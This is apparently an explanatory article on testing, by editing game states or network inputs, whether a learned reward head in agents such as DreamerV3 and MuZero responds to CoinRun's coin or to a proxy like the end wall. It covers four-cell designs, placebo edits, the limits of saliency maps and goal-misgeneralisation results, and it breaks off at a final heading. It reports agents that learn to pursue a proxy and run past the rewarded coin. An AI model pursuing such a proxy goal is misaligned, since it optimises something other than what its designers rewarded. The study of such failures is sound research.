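# Testing by intervention whether a learned reward head responds to the true source of reward

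## What a reward head is, and why test accuracy does not show what it responds to

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step, the environment (such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings) is in some state, and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions, and training changes it to increase the total reward over time.

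Some agents also learn to predict the immediate reward of each step, using a small output network, called the reward head, on top of a larger shared network. A reward head can predict every reward in its training data correctly and still respond to the wrong thing. If touching a coin earns the reward and the coin always stands beside a wall, a head that responds to the wall makes the same predictions as one that responds to the coin. To tell them apart, an experimenter can edit the game, or the numbers inside the network, to separate the coin from the wall, and then see whether the prediction changes.

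Reward is easy to mix up with value, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists the confusion among the practical pitfalls of the field. The reward head predicts what the environment pays for one step. The critic, a separate network, estimates the total future reward from a state, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau \ge 0} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at a step and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.997$, a reward of 10 that is 50 steps ahead adds about 8.6 to the total. An accurate critic therefore outputs about 8.6 in that state, while an accurate reward head outputs 0.

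### What the head reads and how it learns

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind agent that learns a world model (a network that predicts what will follow from an action) and practises inside it. An encoder compresses the screen image into a vector $z_t$, and a second network carries a memory $h_t$ forward from the previous step and action. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state. The reward head is a small network that reads only this latent state, not the pixels, so if the encoder leaves the coin out of the latent state, the head cannot respond to the coin, whatever the head's weights are.

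The loss for the head is $-\log p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head assigned to the reward the environment returned. In practice, the head spreads its probability over a fixed list of possible rewards, and its prediction is the weighted average of that list. The loss compares only the predicted reward with the received one, and does not take into account why the environment gave that reward.

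The same training run also trains the latent state to hold enough information for a decoder to rebuild the image. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports an ablation that blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal. A DreamerV3 latent state therefore probably records most of what is on the screen, including the coin and the wall, so the reward head could use either.

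MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent for board games and Atari, is built differently. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One function turns past observations into a latent state. A second function takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs the predicted reward for that step and the next latent state. The reward head is one output of this second function, so it reads the state before the action and the action itself. In training, the model runs forward five steps along actions the agent took, and a loss term at each step compares the predicted reward with the observed one.

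MuZero has no decoder. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that its latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. When coin and wall always occur together, the latent state could leave one of them out without making any of those predictions worse. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) likewise removed Dreamer's reconstruction signal, on the ground that it makes the model carry information the task does not need. That may well be good engineering, but it means that a test on such an agent examines the encoder and the head together, since the encoder may already have dropped one of the features.

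### From predicted reward to action

MuZero plans before every move. It grows a tree of imagined action sequences, 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in the board games, and scores each sequence by adding up predicted rewards and then the critic's estimate $v^{l}$ for the state where the sequence stops, $l$ steps ahead:

$$G = \sum_{\tau=0}^{l-1} \gamma^{\tau} r_{1+\tau} + \gamma^{l} v^{l}$$

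The search visits promising actions more often, and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its visit count. The search results also serve as training targets for the policy network, as *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains. A mistaken reward head can therefore distort both the current move and, through the training targets, later moves.

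When DreamerV3 acts, its policy samples an action based on the latent state, without planning. The reward head is used earlier, in training, to predict rewards for the imagined trajectories that the world model generates. The critic learns from the resulting totals, and the policy learns to increase them. The critic also trains on recorded play with the actual rewards from the environment, but at a lower weight (0.3, against 1 for imagined play). Hafner and colleagues noticed that a randomly initialised reward head and critic could predict large rewards early in training and delay learning, so they initialised the output weights of both to zero.

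A successor, Dreamer 4, depends on its reward head even more. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* how they trained it without any live interaction. In the last phase of training, the policy learns only from imagined play, and the reward head supplies every reward. If the head responded to the wrong feature, meaning that changing that feature alone changed its prediction, the policy would be training towards that feature with no new reward from the environment to correct it.

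### CoinRun

The running example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The player starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles between them kill on contact. The level ends when the player touches the coin, dies, or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image and has seven distinct actions (*Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward.

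A generator builds CoinRun levels from random seeds, so the supply is practically endless. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which made CoinRun part of the Procgen suite of games, lists what the generator varies: the number and type of platform sections, the placement of crates, and the location and type of obstacles. The list does not include the coin's position at the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a training version in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

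Below, the "reward source" is the event that causes the environment to give reward, which here is touching the coin. A "proxy feature" accompanies the reward source in training but causes no reward itself, as with the end wall.

### Why a perfect score leaves the question open

Let $C$ be 1 on a step where the player reaches the coin and 0 otherwise, and let $W$ be 1 on a step where the player reaches the end wall and 0 otherwise. The true reward is $10C$. Consider a family of heads that mix the two features, with a weight $a$ on the coin:

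$$\hat r = 10\,[\,aC + (1-a)W\,]$$

A head with $a = 1$ responds to the coin alone, and a head with $a = 0$ to the wall alone. The prediction error on any step is $\hat r - 10C = 10(1-a)(W - C)$, so the average squared error is

$$100\,(1-a)^2 \, P(C \neq W)$$

where $P(C \neq W)$ is the share of steps on which one of the two happens without the other. If $C = W$ throughout the training data, that share is zero, and so is the error, for every value of $a$. The choice of squared error does not matter here. All the heads in the family make identical predictions on the training data, and any loss computed from predictions scores them identically. The slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is also zero everywhere, so training exerts no pull towards the coin.

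Held-out levels from the same generator as the training levels do not show whether a head responds to the coin or the wall. Cobbe and colleagues drew training and test levels from one distribution so that the gap between the two scores would measure overfitting, the memorising of particular levels. The design is sound for that purpose, but it cannot detect a wall-keyed head, which generalises to new levels as well as a coin-keyed head does because $C = W$ holds there too. Their largest training set exposed an agent to about two million different levels, and two million more from the same generator would still leave $a$ undetermined.

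Ordinary data can rule out some of the wrong features a head might respond to. A head that predicted 10 whenever the coin was visible would be wrong on every frame where the player can see the coin but has not touched it yet. The head also cannot rely on the episode ending, because death ends episodes too and gives no reward. The data cannot rule out features that switch on at the same step as the reward and at no other.

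The exact tie is an idealisation, because a player might occasionally jump over the coin and touch the wall first. If this happens on one step in 100,000, a head that responds only to the wall has an average squared error of 0.001, where missing a single coin gives a squared error of 100. Training would then slightly favour the head that responds to the coin, but both heads would look excellent to someone reading the average error on held-out levels.

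Langosco and colleagues connect this situation with what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call underspecification, meaning that a deep network can learn many patterns that explain the training data equally well. Which pattern it learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, which are their built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy rests on simpler features. One could guess from this that a tall wall is easier for a network to pick up than a small coin, but this would be only a guess until tested.

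### Observing and intervening

Observing means letting the game run, recording $C$, $W$ and the prediction at each step, and looking for patterns. This fails in CoinRun because the generator places the coin by the wall, so every recorded level has it there. The average prediction on steps where the player reaches the wall is 10 for every head in the family. If the coin and the wall always occur together, the recordings contain no steps with the wall but not the coin. If they almost always occur together, the recordings contain a few such steps, but these probably differ from normal play in other ways too (an unusual jump, an unusual level), and those differences could explain the prediction just as well as the wall could.

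To intervene is to set the features by hand and override whatever normally determines them. The experimenter moves the coin to the middle of the level and has the player touch it there, which gives $C = 1$ and $W = 0$. Or she deletes the coin and walks the player to the wall, which gives $C = 0$ and $W = 1$. Causal inference has a notation for this, $do(C=0, W=1)$, to keep it apart from merely coming across a case where $C=0$ and $W=1$. The predictions now differ:

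| Player reaches | True reward | Head with $a = 1$ | Head with $a = 0.5$ | Head with $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coin and wall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| coin only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| wall only | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Ordinary play supplies only the first two rows, where all the heads agree. In the third row the prediction is $10a$, so dividing the head's output by 10 gives $a$. The fourth row's prediction, $10(1-a)$, then checks the formula. If a head outputs 7 for the coin alone, the formula implies 3 for the wall alone. If the wall alone gives 10 instead, the head is not a weighted mix of the two features, and no single value of $a$ describes it.

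Adding levels with displaced coins to the training set would also break the correlation between the coin and its usual position, but it would produce a new head without showing what the original one responds to. An intervention test keeps the original head's weights fixed and changes only its input.

Edited states are built to be unlike anything in the training data, so a strange prediction may reflect that unfamiliarity more than the coin or the wall. The algebra depends on the assumption that the edit changes $C$ or $W$ and nothing else that the head responds to. Much of the practical work in such a test goes into making that assumption believable.

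### The head, the critic and the policy

Knowing what the reward head responds to does not establish what the critic values or what the policy pursues, because each is trained on its own target. Since the coin is always beside the wall in training, each could separately learn to rely on either one. The critic has to predict future total reward, and in the training levels nearness to the wall predicts it as well as nearness to the coin does. A critic can therefore respond to the wall even when the reward head responds to the coin. Training on imagined play would probably not fix this, because a world model that has only been trained on coins beside walls will tend to generate coins beside walls. The policy could also learn simply to keep going right.

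Langosco and colleagues found such a split in an agent that has a policy and a critic but no reward head. The critic assigned high value to the wall, while the policy kept moving the agent right, past it.

An agent's behaviour is weak evidence about its reward head for the same reason. If a DreamerV3 agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level, its head might still predict 10 for touching that coin, since the policy does not use the head when it acts. Even complete knowledge of the behaviour would not be enough to show what the head responds to, because different reward functions can induce the same behaviour.

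MuZero consults its reward head at every move, which may make its behaviour agree more closely with the head, but the head's prediction for a step can affect the move only if the search reaches that step. With a displaced coin two steps away, a coin-keyed head adds $0.997 \times 10 = 9.97$ to the score of the sequence that touches it, and a wall-keyed head adds nothing, so the agent's choice would plausibly depend on the head. With the coin ten steps away, seven actions allow about 282 million sequences, and in an Atari-style game the search runs only 50 simulations, guided by the policy network and the critic. If neither favours moving towards the coin, the search may never reach a step that touches it, and the head's prediction for that step then has no effect on the move, whether it is right or wrong.

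## Choosing which features to edit and in which combinations

An intervention test starts with the environment's source code, because the code defines the reward source. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation for the suite that contains CoinRun, the code specific to each game is often under 300 lines, so a tester can read all of it. She finds every line that changes the reward and records its condition. CoinRun has one condition, which is that the player touches the coin. Some games have several, and each needs its own test. In Chaser, a maze game, the player gets a small reward for each orb and a large one for finishing the level. Finishing requires collecting all the orbs, so the last orb presumably triggers both rewards.

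The same reading produces a list of candidate proxy features. It includes anything the generator places at a fixed position relative to the reward source and anything the game changes on the step that gives the reward. For CoinRun, these are the end wall, the lack of any platform further right, the distance the player has covered (which a network with memory could track), and the change of scene when the level ends.

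Some games display a candidate feature on the screen. Jumper, another Procgen game, gives reward only for reaching a carrot and shows a compass with the direction and distance to it. A reward head could respond to the compass instead of the carrot. The problem is worse in Atari games, where the reward is usually the change in score and many games display the score. A head that used only the digits would predict reward almost perfectly.

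### Seeing the coin and touching it

"Coin present" can mean that the coin is on the screen or that the player is touching it, and only touching it gives reward. Deleting the coin removes both, so a tester who wants to know which one the head responds to also needs a near miss, with the coin in view but just out of the player's reach. The correct prediction for a near miss is 0, but a near miss and a touch differ by very few pixels, so it would not be surprising if the head sometimes confused them.

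Procgen resets the game automatically, so the current step is never on a completed level, according to its changelog (reproduced by PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages). Presumably, then, the image that arrives with the reward of 10 is the opening frame of the next level, and the agent never sees the player on top of the coin. This hardly matters for a MuZero-style head, which predicts the reward before that image arrives. A DreamerV3-style head reads the latent state after the action, so it would have to rely on its memory of the approach and on the sudden change of scene.

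Suppose a reward head responds to a wall followed by a change of scene. The tester deletes the coin and walks the player to the wall. With no coin to end the level, the scene stays the same and the head predicts 0. She would wrongly conclude that the head needs the coin. One remedy is to show the network the same next image in every condition, including those where the real game would have continued. Training code differs in how it handles the ends of episodes, so she should check which images the agent received in training before designing the test.

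### What saliency maps can add to the list

A saliency map is a heat map over the input image that marks the regions to which a network's output is most sensitive. Some methods compute the sensitivity from the network's gradients, and others blur a patch or mask an object and record how much the output changes. A tester can make such a map for a reward head and use bright regions she had not thought of to add features to her list, but the map alone is weak grounds for a conclusion about what the head responds to.

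Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a trained Pong agent that used the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. The opponent moves up and down with the ball, so the two heights nearly always agree, and the agent's performance falls when the experimenter hides the opponent or changes how it moves. Maps of the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, and did not show what the agent used each object for.

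Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about reinforcement learning agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then formed three hypotheses of their own by watching saliency maps, and tested them on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They edited the state of the game and used the game's own code to draw each edited image.

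In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a popular account holds that trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. The maps are bright at the tunnel. If the tunnel itself were responsible, the bright region should move with it. To test this, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in another version also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The brightness at the tunnel weakened as the bricks moved left and grew as they moved right, so it depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

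Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. There the maps highlighted the printed score about as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. The experimenters tried four edits:

- resetting the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals
- holding it fixed for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

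They ran 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of each game. The edits reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early, while the score's brightness on the maps stayed close to its level in the unedited game. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The main text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, whereas the appendix reports small p-values for three of the four, but none of the correlations is large. The maps correctly highlighted the score as something that mattered, but they gave almost no indication of how much damage a particular edit would do.

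The last hypothesis was that the Amidar agent pays attention to enemies when they come close. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and brightness had a statistically significant correlation for two of the five enemies, but the correlations were weak and opposite in sign. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer and farther by hand, all five slopes were close to zero and none was significant.

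All this concerns policies, and the tunnel and enemy studies measured the map itself as the outcome. A reward head is easier to test because it outputs a single number, which the tester can read directly after each edit.

### Matched pairs

Each candidate on the list calls for matched pairs of states that differ in one feature and are otherwise identical. The tester saves the game a few steps before the player reaches the coin, edits one feature in a copy, and plays the same actions in both versions. Procgen has functions for saving and restoring a game, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* notes that its transitions are deterministic, so two runs from one saved state diverge only if the tester changes something. Subtracting one prediction from the other within a pair also cancels the effect of whatever varies between levels, such as scenery and obstacles.

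For a DreamerV3-style agent, the tester should restore the saved memory $h_t$ along with the game state before each run, or traces of one edit will carry over into the next. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would work badly for repeated edits on recurrent networks, which retain information from step to step.

The difficulty of an edit depends on the software. Procgen returns a saved game as a string of bytes, so deleting a coin probably means changing the game's C++ code. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) rewrote the suite as *C-Procgen*, which exposes more than 200 settings across the 16 games, including map size and the player's speed and jumping ability. A stronger jump, for example, might carry the player over the coin to the wall, although it would also change the approach. The settings take effect between episodes, so they cannot alter a level halfway through.

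*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), which Atrey and colleagues used for their experiments, makes such edits much easier. It rebuilds Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that a tester can pause a game at any point, export its state, change it and resume. Separate data structures hold what normally stays fixed for a whole game and what can change from frame to frame. A short Python script can rewrite the configuration, which is structured text. In their demonstrations, Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 different angles, left a single brick standing in a column, changed the rule by which Amidar's enemies move, and removed two of the three shields in Space Invaders.

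Tosch and colleagues ran into two problems with Amidar that a tester of reward heads could easily meet. First, the enemies in the original game appear to follow a fixed table of positions. If a tester moves an enemy, the game puts it back on its table at the next step, so the edit doesn't last. They had to replace the table with a real movement rule before they could test anything. Second, when they surrounded the player with enemies, the agent did surprisingly well because it used its jump button to pass them. When they disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under every movement rule except the table it had trained on.

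Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, which edits other Atari games by overwriting values in their working memory. It offers more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. To check that a variation did not just make the game harder, they recruited 128 people to play the original and edited versions of 15 games. A tester of reward heads can check an edit more easily by running the edited game and recording the reward it gives. If a moved coin does not give a reward of 10 on contact, the edit has broken something.

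A worse problem is an edit that changes too much. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for an edit that alters other relevant parts of the system along with the intended one, such as teleporting the agent. Moving the CoinRun coin to the middle of the level is fairly fat-handed. It removes the wall from the scene, as intended, but the player also touches the coin earlier, on different ground, with platforms still ahead. If the code allows it, removing the wall and leaving the coin where it was changes less. A tester who can't remove the wall without moving the coin might build a wall beside the coin in its new place. If the prediction then returns to normal, the missing wall had changed it, not the new location.

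### Placebo edits and the outcome measure

A placebo edit measures how strongly the head reacts to an edited picture just because it looks unfamiliar. It changes a feature that should not matter by about as much as the real edit changes its target. If the real edit deletes the coin, the placebo deletes a crate of similar size at a similar distance from the player. If the real edit moves the coin ten tiles, the placebo moves a crate ten tiles. If deleting the crate lowers the prediction by 0.3 and deleting the coin lowers it by 0.35, the coin itself accounts for only about 0.05 of the drop.

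Procgen's built-in display options can serve as cruder placebos. They can turn the background black, restrict a game to one visual theme, or replace its artwork with plain coloured rectangles. These options change far more pixels than deleting a coin does, so a head that keeps its prediction under them is probably robust to small edits too. If the prediction changes, the reason may only be that the head was never trained on black backgrounds. At the other extreme, HackAtari has a version of Space Invaders that shifts the shields sideways by one or three pixels, often too little for a person to notice.

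A placebo is a valid control only if its feature is irrelevant. If the generator tended to put crates near the coin, the crate would itself be a candidate proxy. Several different placebos are safer than one, and the tester should read the generator's code for each, as she did for the coin.

The tester also has to fix the outcome measure before looking at any results. A reward head gives a prediction at every step, and an edit may shift the predicted reward a step earlier or later. With ten steps and a few ways of summarising them, a tester who chooses the measure afterwards is likely to find a difference somewhere. One reasonable measure is the largest prediction in a window of three steps around the planned contact, divided by 10 so that 1 stands for the full reward of the coin. DreamerV3's prediction is an average over possible rewards, so a prediction of 5 can mean that the head puts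 most of its probability near 5 or that it splits it between 0 and 10. The tester should therefore write down in advance whether she will record the average or the probability near 10, and which pairs she will compare.

### The four-cell design

The matched pairs for one proxy feature fit into a four-cell design, with the reward source and the proxy feature each present or absent. $y_{CW}$ is the average prediction in a cell, where $C$ is 1 if the player touches the coin and $W$ is 1 if the player reaches the wall. $y_{11}$ and $y_{00}$ come from ordinary play, while $y_{10}$ (coin only) and $y_{01}$ (wall only) come from edits.

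The main effect of the coin is the average change in the prediction from adding the coin, once with the wall there and once without it:

$$E_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{11} - y_{01}) + (y_{10} - y_{00})\right]$$

The main effect of the wall has the same form:

$$E_W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{11} - y_{10}) + (y_{01} - y_{00})\right]$$

The interaction is the difference between what the coin adds at the wall and what it adds elsewhere:

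$$I = (y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00})$$

Some textbooks halve the interaction as well, so values from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same convention. Swapping coin and wall leaves $I$ unchanged. For the earlier family of heads with weight $a$ on the coin, the formulas give $E_C = a$, $E_W = 1-a$ and $I = 0$. A positive interaction means that the two features together add more to the predicted reward than the sum of what each adds alone. The interaction is negative for a head that predicts the reward when either feature is present, because the second feature then adds nothing.

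The following numbers are invented. Two heads, A and B, are both highly and equally accurate on ordinary play. A tester measures each head's output in all four cells, on a scale where 1 is the full reward. The last column gives the values for a head that responds only to the coin and makes no errors.

| | Head A | Head B | Coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Coin only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
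| Wall only | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Main effect of coin, $E_C$ | 0.08 | 0.495 | 1 |
| Main effect of wall, $E_W$ | 0.86 | 0.445 | 0 |
| Interaction, $I$ | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0 |

The most obvious edit is to move the coin away from the wall, which compares the top two rows. The prediction drops from 0.96 to 0.10 in both heads. This shows that neither head responds to the coin alone, and a tester who made only this edit might well report that both had learned the wall.

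Removing the coin and leaving the wall distinguishes the two heads. Head A's output falls only from 0.96 to 0.88, because it depends on the wall and hardly at all on the coin. Head B's output falls from 0.96 to 0.05, because it is high only when the coin and the wall are both present. Head B therefore wrongly predicts low reward for a coin away from the wall, but correctly predicts low reward for a wall without a coin. Head A gets both cases wrong, and a policy trained on its predictions would learn to run to a wall with no coin.

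For head B, the coin adds 0.91 at the wall and 0.08 elsewhere. The coin's main effect, 0.495, is the average of these two values and doesn't show how much they differ. When the interaction is large, the differences inside the brackets are more informative than the main effects.

### When a cell is missing

Some combinations of features are hard to build. In Leaper, a Procgen game modelled on Frogger, the player earns the reward by crossing several lanes and reaching the finish line. Having no lanes left to cross is an obvious proxy feature. Putting a finish line in the middle of the road would present the reward source without the proxy, but it would take new game code, and the result might look so odd that nobody could interpret the reward head's prediction.

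With only three cells, the tester can't estimate the interaction, and the other losses depend on which cell is missing. Without the wall-only cell, heads A and B give identical results. Without the coin-only cell, head B looks the same as a head that responds to the coin alone, since both predict the reward at the wall only when the coin is there. The cell with neither feature is usually easy to fill, because ordinary play includes many steps on plain ground. Without it, a head that predicts the full reward in the other three cells could be responding to either feature, or could always predict a high value.

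It is tempting to fill the gap by assuming that the effects add up. For the wall-only cell this gives

$$y_{01} = y_{11} - y_{10} + y_{00} = 0.96 - 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.88$$

for both heads. The estimate is exactly right for head A and too high by 0.83 for head B. The size of the error is always the interaction, which is the quantity that the tester has just assumed to be zero. A more honest report would give the differences she could measure and name the kinds of head that remain possible.

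A long list of candidate features can produce more combinations than a tester can easily cover. The coin and four proxy features, for example, have $2^5 = 32$. A tester can instead run a separate four-cell design for each proxy, leaving the other proxies as they were in training. The designs share two cells, so ten cells are enough. However, these designs can miss redundant proxies. Suppose a head predicts the reward if it finds either the end wall or the lack of further platforms. Removing the wall alone doesn't change the prediction, and neither does adding platforms beyond it, so the tests wrongly suggest that the head uses neither proxy. The jump button in Amidar hid the agent's weakness in much the same way. The tester should therefore add at least one cell that keeps the coin and removes all the suspected proxies together. The opposite case, with all the proxies but no coin, is already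 among the shared cells.

### Letting an agent look for the informative cases

A tester can only edit features she has thought of. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) automate the choice of what to change for the related problem of learning which variables in an environment affect which others.

Volodin and colleagues base part of their argument on a small example about predicting reward. Two routes lead to a reward of 1. A feature $f_1$ marks the reward on both routes but fails to appear with probability $p$. A second feature, $f_2$, is always present on the easy route and never on the hard one. At the rewarded steps, the average squared error is $p$ when relying on $f_1$ and $q$ when relying on $f_2$, where $q$ is the share of rewarded episodes that took the hard route. If the hard route requires $n$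 correct choices in a row, random play makes $q$ about $1/2^n$. With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 10$, the errors are 0.05 for $f_1$ and about 0.001 for $f_2$, so the learner will prefer the spurious $f_2$ to the dependable $f_1$. An agent that always took the hard route would raise the error of $f_2$ to 1 and leave that of $f_1$ at 0.05. They therefore define the right model as the one with the smallest error under the worst possible policy.

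Something similar could happen in CoinRun even if the coin and the wall did not coincide in a few training levels. The coin is small, and if the encoder sometimes misses it but always represents the wall clearly, a head could predict reward better on the training data by relying on the wall.

The experiments use a gridworld, a game on a small board of squares. The player must eat food to stay alive and can collect keys to open chests that give reward. In two of the layouts, the player usually picks up a key before eating. The food signal is noisy, so a model trained on ordinary play learns to treat holding a key as part of what restores health. To expose the mistake, the player has to use up the key on a chest and then eat.

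The method is a loop. A program fits a simple linear model to recorded play, predicting each variable from the values one step earlier. It then designs a temporary reward that sends an agent after evidence against the model, trains the agent on that reward, adds the new play to the data and fits the model again. Volodin and colleagues compared three temporary rewards:

- The "edge" reward targets one suspected link and pays the agent for making the supposed cause high and the supposed effect low.
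- The "node" reward pays for bringing one variable to a chosen value while keeping the rest of the behaviour much as it was.
- The "loss" reward pays for any situation in which the model predicts badly.

Random play and play for the ordinary reward almost never led to the correct model on these two layouts, but the temporary rewards led to it more often. The loss reward did best on the layout with a fixed map, because the edge and node versions first had to pick the right link or variable. The edge and node versions also stopped finding good policies as the number of features grew, so they may work poorly with a long list of candidates.

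The method recovers the structure of the environment from hand-designed features, whereas a tester of reward heads already knows the structure from the code and wants to know what a trained network responds to. The loss reward seems the easiest to adapt. The tester would freeze the reward head and train a separate agent, using the gap between the predicted and actual reward as that agent's reward. In CoinRun, the agent might learn to jump over the coin and touch the wall, and it might also find a failure the tester had not listed. But it could only reach states that the game's rules allow, so it could not delete a coin or remove a wall. The tester would treat any failure it found as another candidate, with its own matched pairs and placebo edits.

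## Moving and removing the goal object: what policies and critics did

The example of the coin and the wall comes from experiments on policies and critics. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then moved the coin in CoinRun and watched where a trained agent went. Other groups have since repeated or extended the work. None of the agents in these studies had a reward head, so the results can't show what a reward head responds to. But the same edits can be used to test one, and most of the ways of misreading the results still apply.

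### Moving the coin

The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place by the wall. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. The retained skills matter as evidence because an agent that failed early in the level would not have shown what it was pursuing.

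Moving the coin separates it from everything else at the end of the level. The result shows that the policy mostly does not head for the coin, but not what it heads for instead, because the end wall, the far-right position and the rightward direction still occur together. The policy cannot be tracking the distance covered, one of the candidates listed earlier, because this network receives a single frame at a time and has no memory.

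Touching the coin also ends the level, so the agent never experienced a step after the coin in training, and nothing taught it to stop or turn back. A policy that always ran right earned the same reward as one that ran right only as far as the coin.

### How often an agent hits the coin by accident

A coin in the middle of a level often lies on the route to the end, so a player who ignores it will still often run into it. The share of coins collected means little unless it is compared with the share such a player would collect.

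Langosco and colleagues estimated this with an invisible coin, which stays in the game but does not appear on the screen. Even when no training level had a displaced coin, their agent missed visible coins less often than a player who could not see them would have, so the coin apparently had some effect on its policy.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training method, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They averaged results over 10 training runs, testing each on 1,000 episodes. When they hid the coin from the agent trained in the default setting, it earned nearly the same reward as with the coin in view. They concluded that it picked up coins only by chance on its way to the end.

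These two results differ slightly, which could be due to differences in training method, network or coin placement. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position for the coin and dropped it until it landed on something solid. Both results are consistent with the sight of the coin having at most a weak effect on the policy.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline in *CoinRun*, a script that presses right, right-and-jump and right-and-down at random. They compared it with a standard agent, trained on the same number of levels and steps as in the original experiment, and with two versions of an agent trained with their own algorithm, ACE. They tested the trained agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

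| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing two candidate goals at once | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The standard agent beats the script by 3.63 points. With 50,000 levels, the standard error of its rate is only about 0.2 points, so the gap is probably real, but its cause is unclear. The script runs into monsters and pits, and an agent that survives longer will pass more coins even if it ignores them. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the plausible explanation. They also saw the standard agent run past coins, and in one case it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with a coin in view behind it.

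The invisible coin is the better baseline because hiding the coin from the trained agent changes only what the agent can see, while the script differs from the agent in both skill and how it responds to the coin. The percentages in the table are not comparable with the original results. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score for the standard agent is quite different from the one in the original paper, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed the use of a different baseline.

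An invisible coin would also be useful for testing a reward head. Unlike a deleted coin, it still gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, so the scene still changes. If a tester makes the coin invisible at its usual place by the wall, the network's input contains everything it did in training except the sight of the coin. A head that responds to the coin should then predict a reward close to 0. That forecast would be wrong, since the game gives 10, but it would suggest that the head responds to the coin.

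### The candidate goals in the ACE experiment

Of these agents, the ACE agent comes closest to having a reward head, because its training produced explicit functions for scoring situations. It started from training levels in which it had received rewards, then spent 50 steps in each of 50 test levels, moving mainly right and receiving no reward information. The algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training. The data for each moment consisted of the last two images and a grey bar encoding the action. The algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

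In the version that scored 71.70%, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each function and picked the function whose image showed the intended goal. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with displaced coins, using that function as its reward. Afterward, it turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind.

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than four-fold improvement, which they calculate by subtracting the script's rate from both agents' rates and dividing 16.20 by 3.63. The small denominator makes the ratio large, and a different baseline would change it a great deal. The rise from 59% to 72% is still substantial, though the agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

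They identified the two functions by looking at high-scoring images and watching what the agent did. They did not remove the coin or the wall from an image and record how the score changed. A high-scoring image of a player beside a coin is some evidence that the function responds to the coin, but other things in the image could also explain the score. Experience with saliency maps has already shown that plausible images can easily mislead.

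### Displaced coins during training

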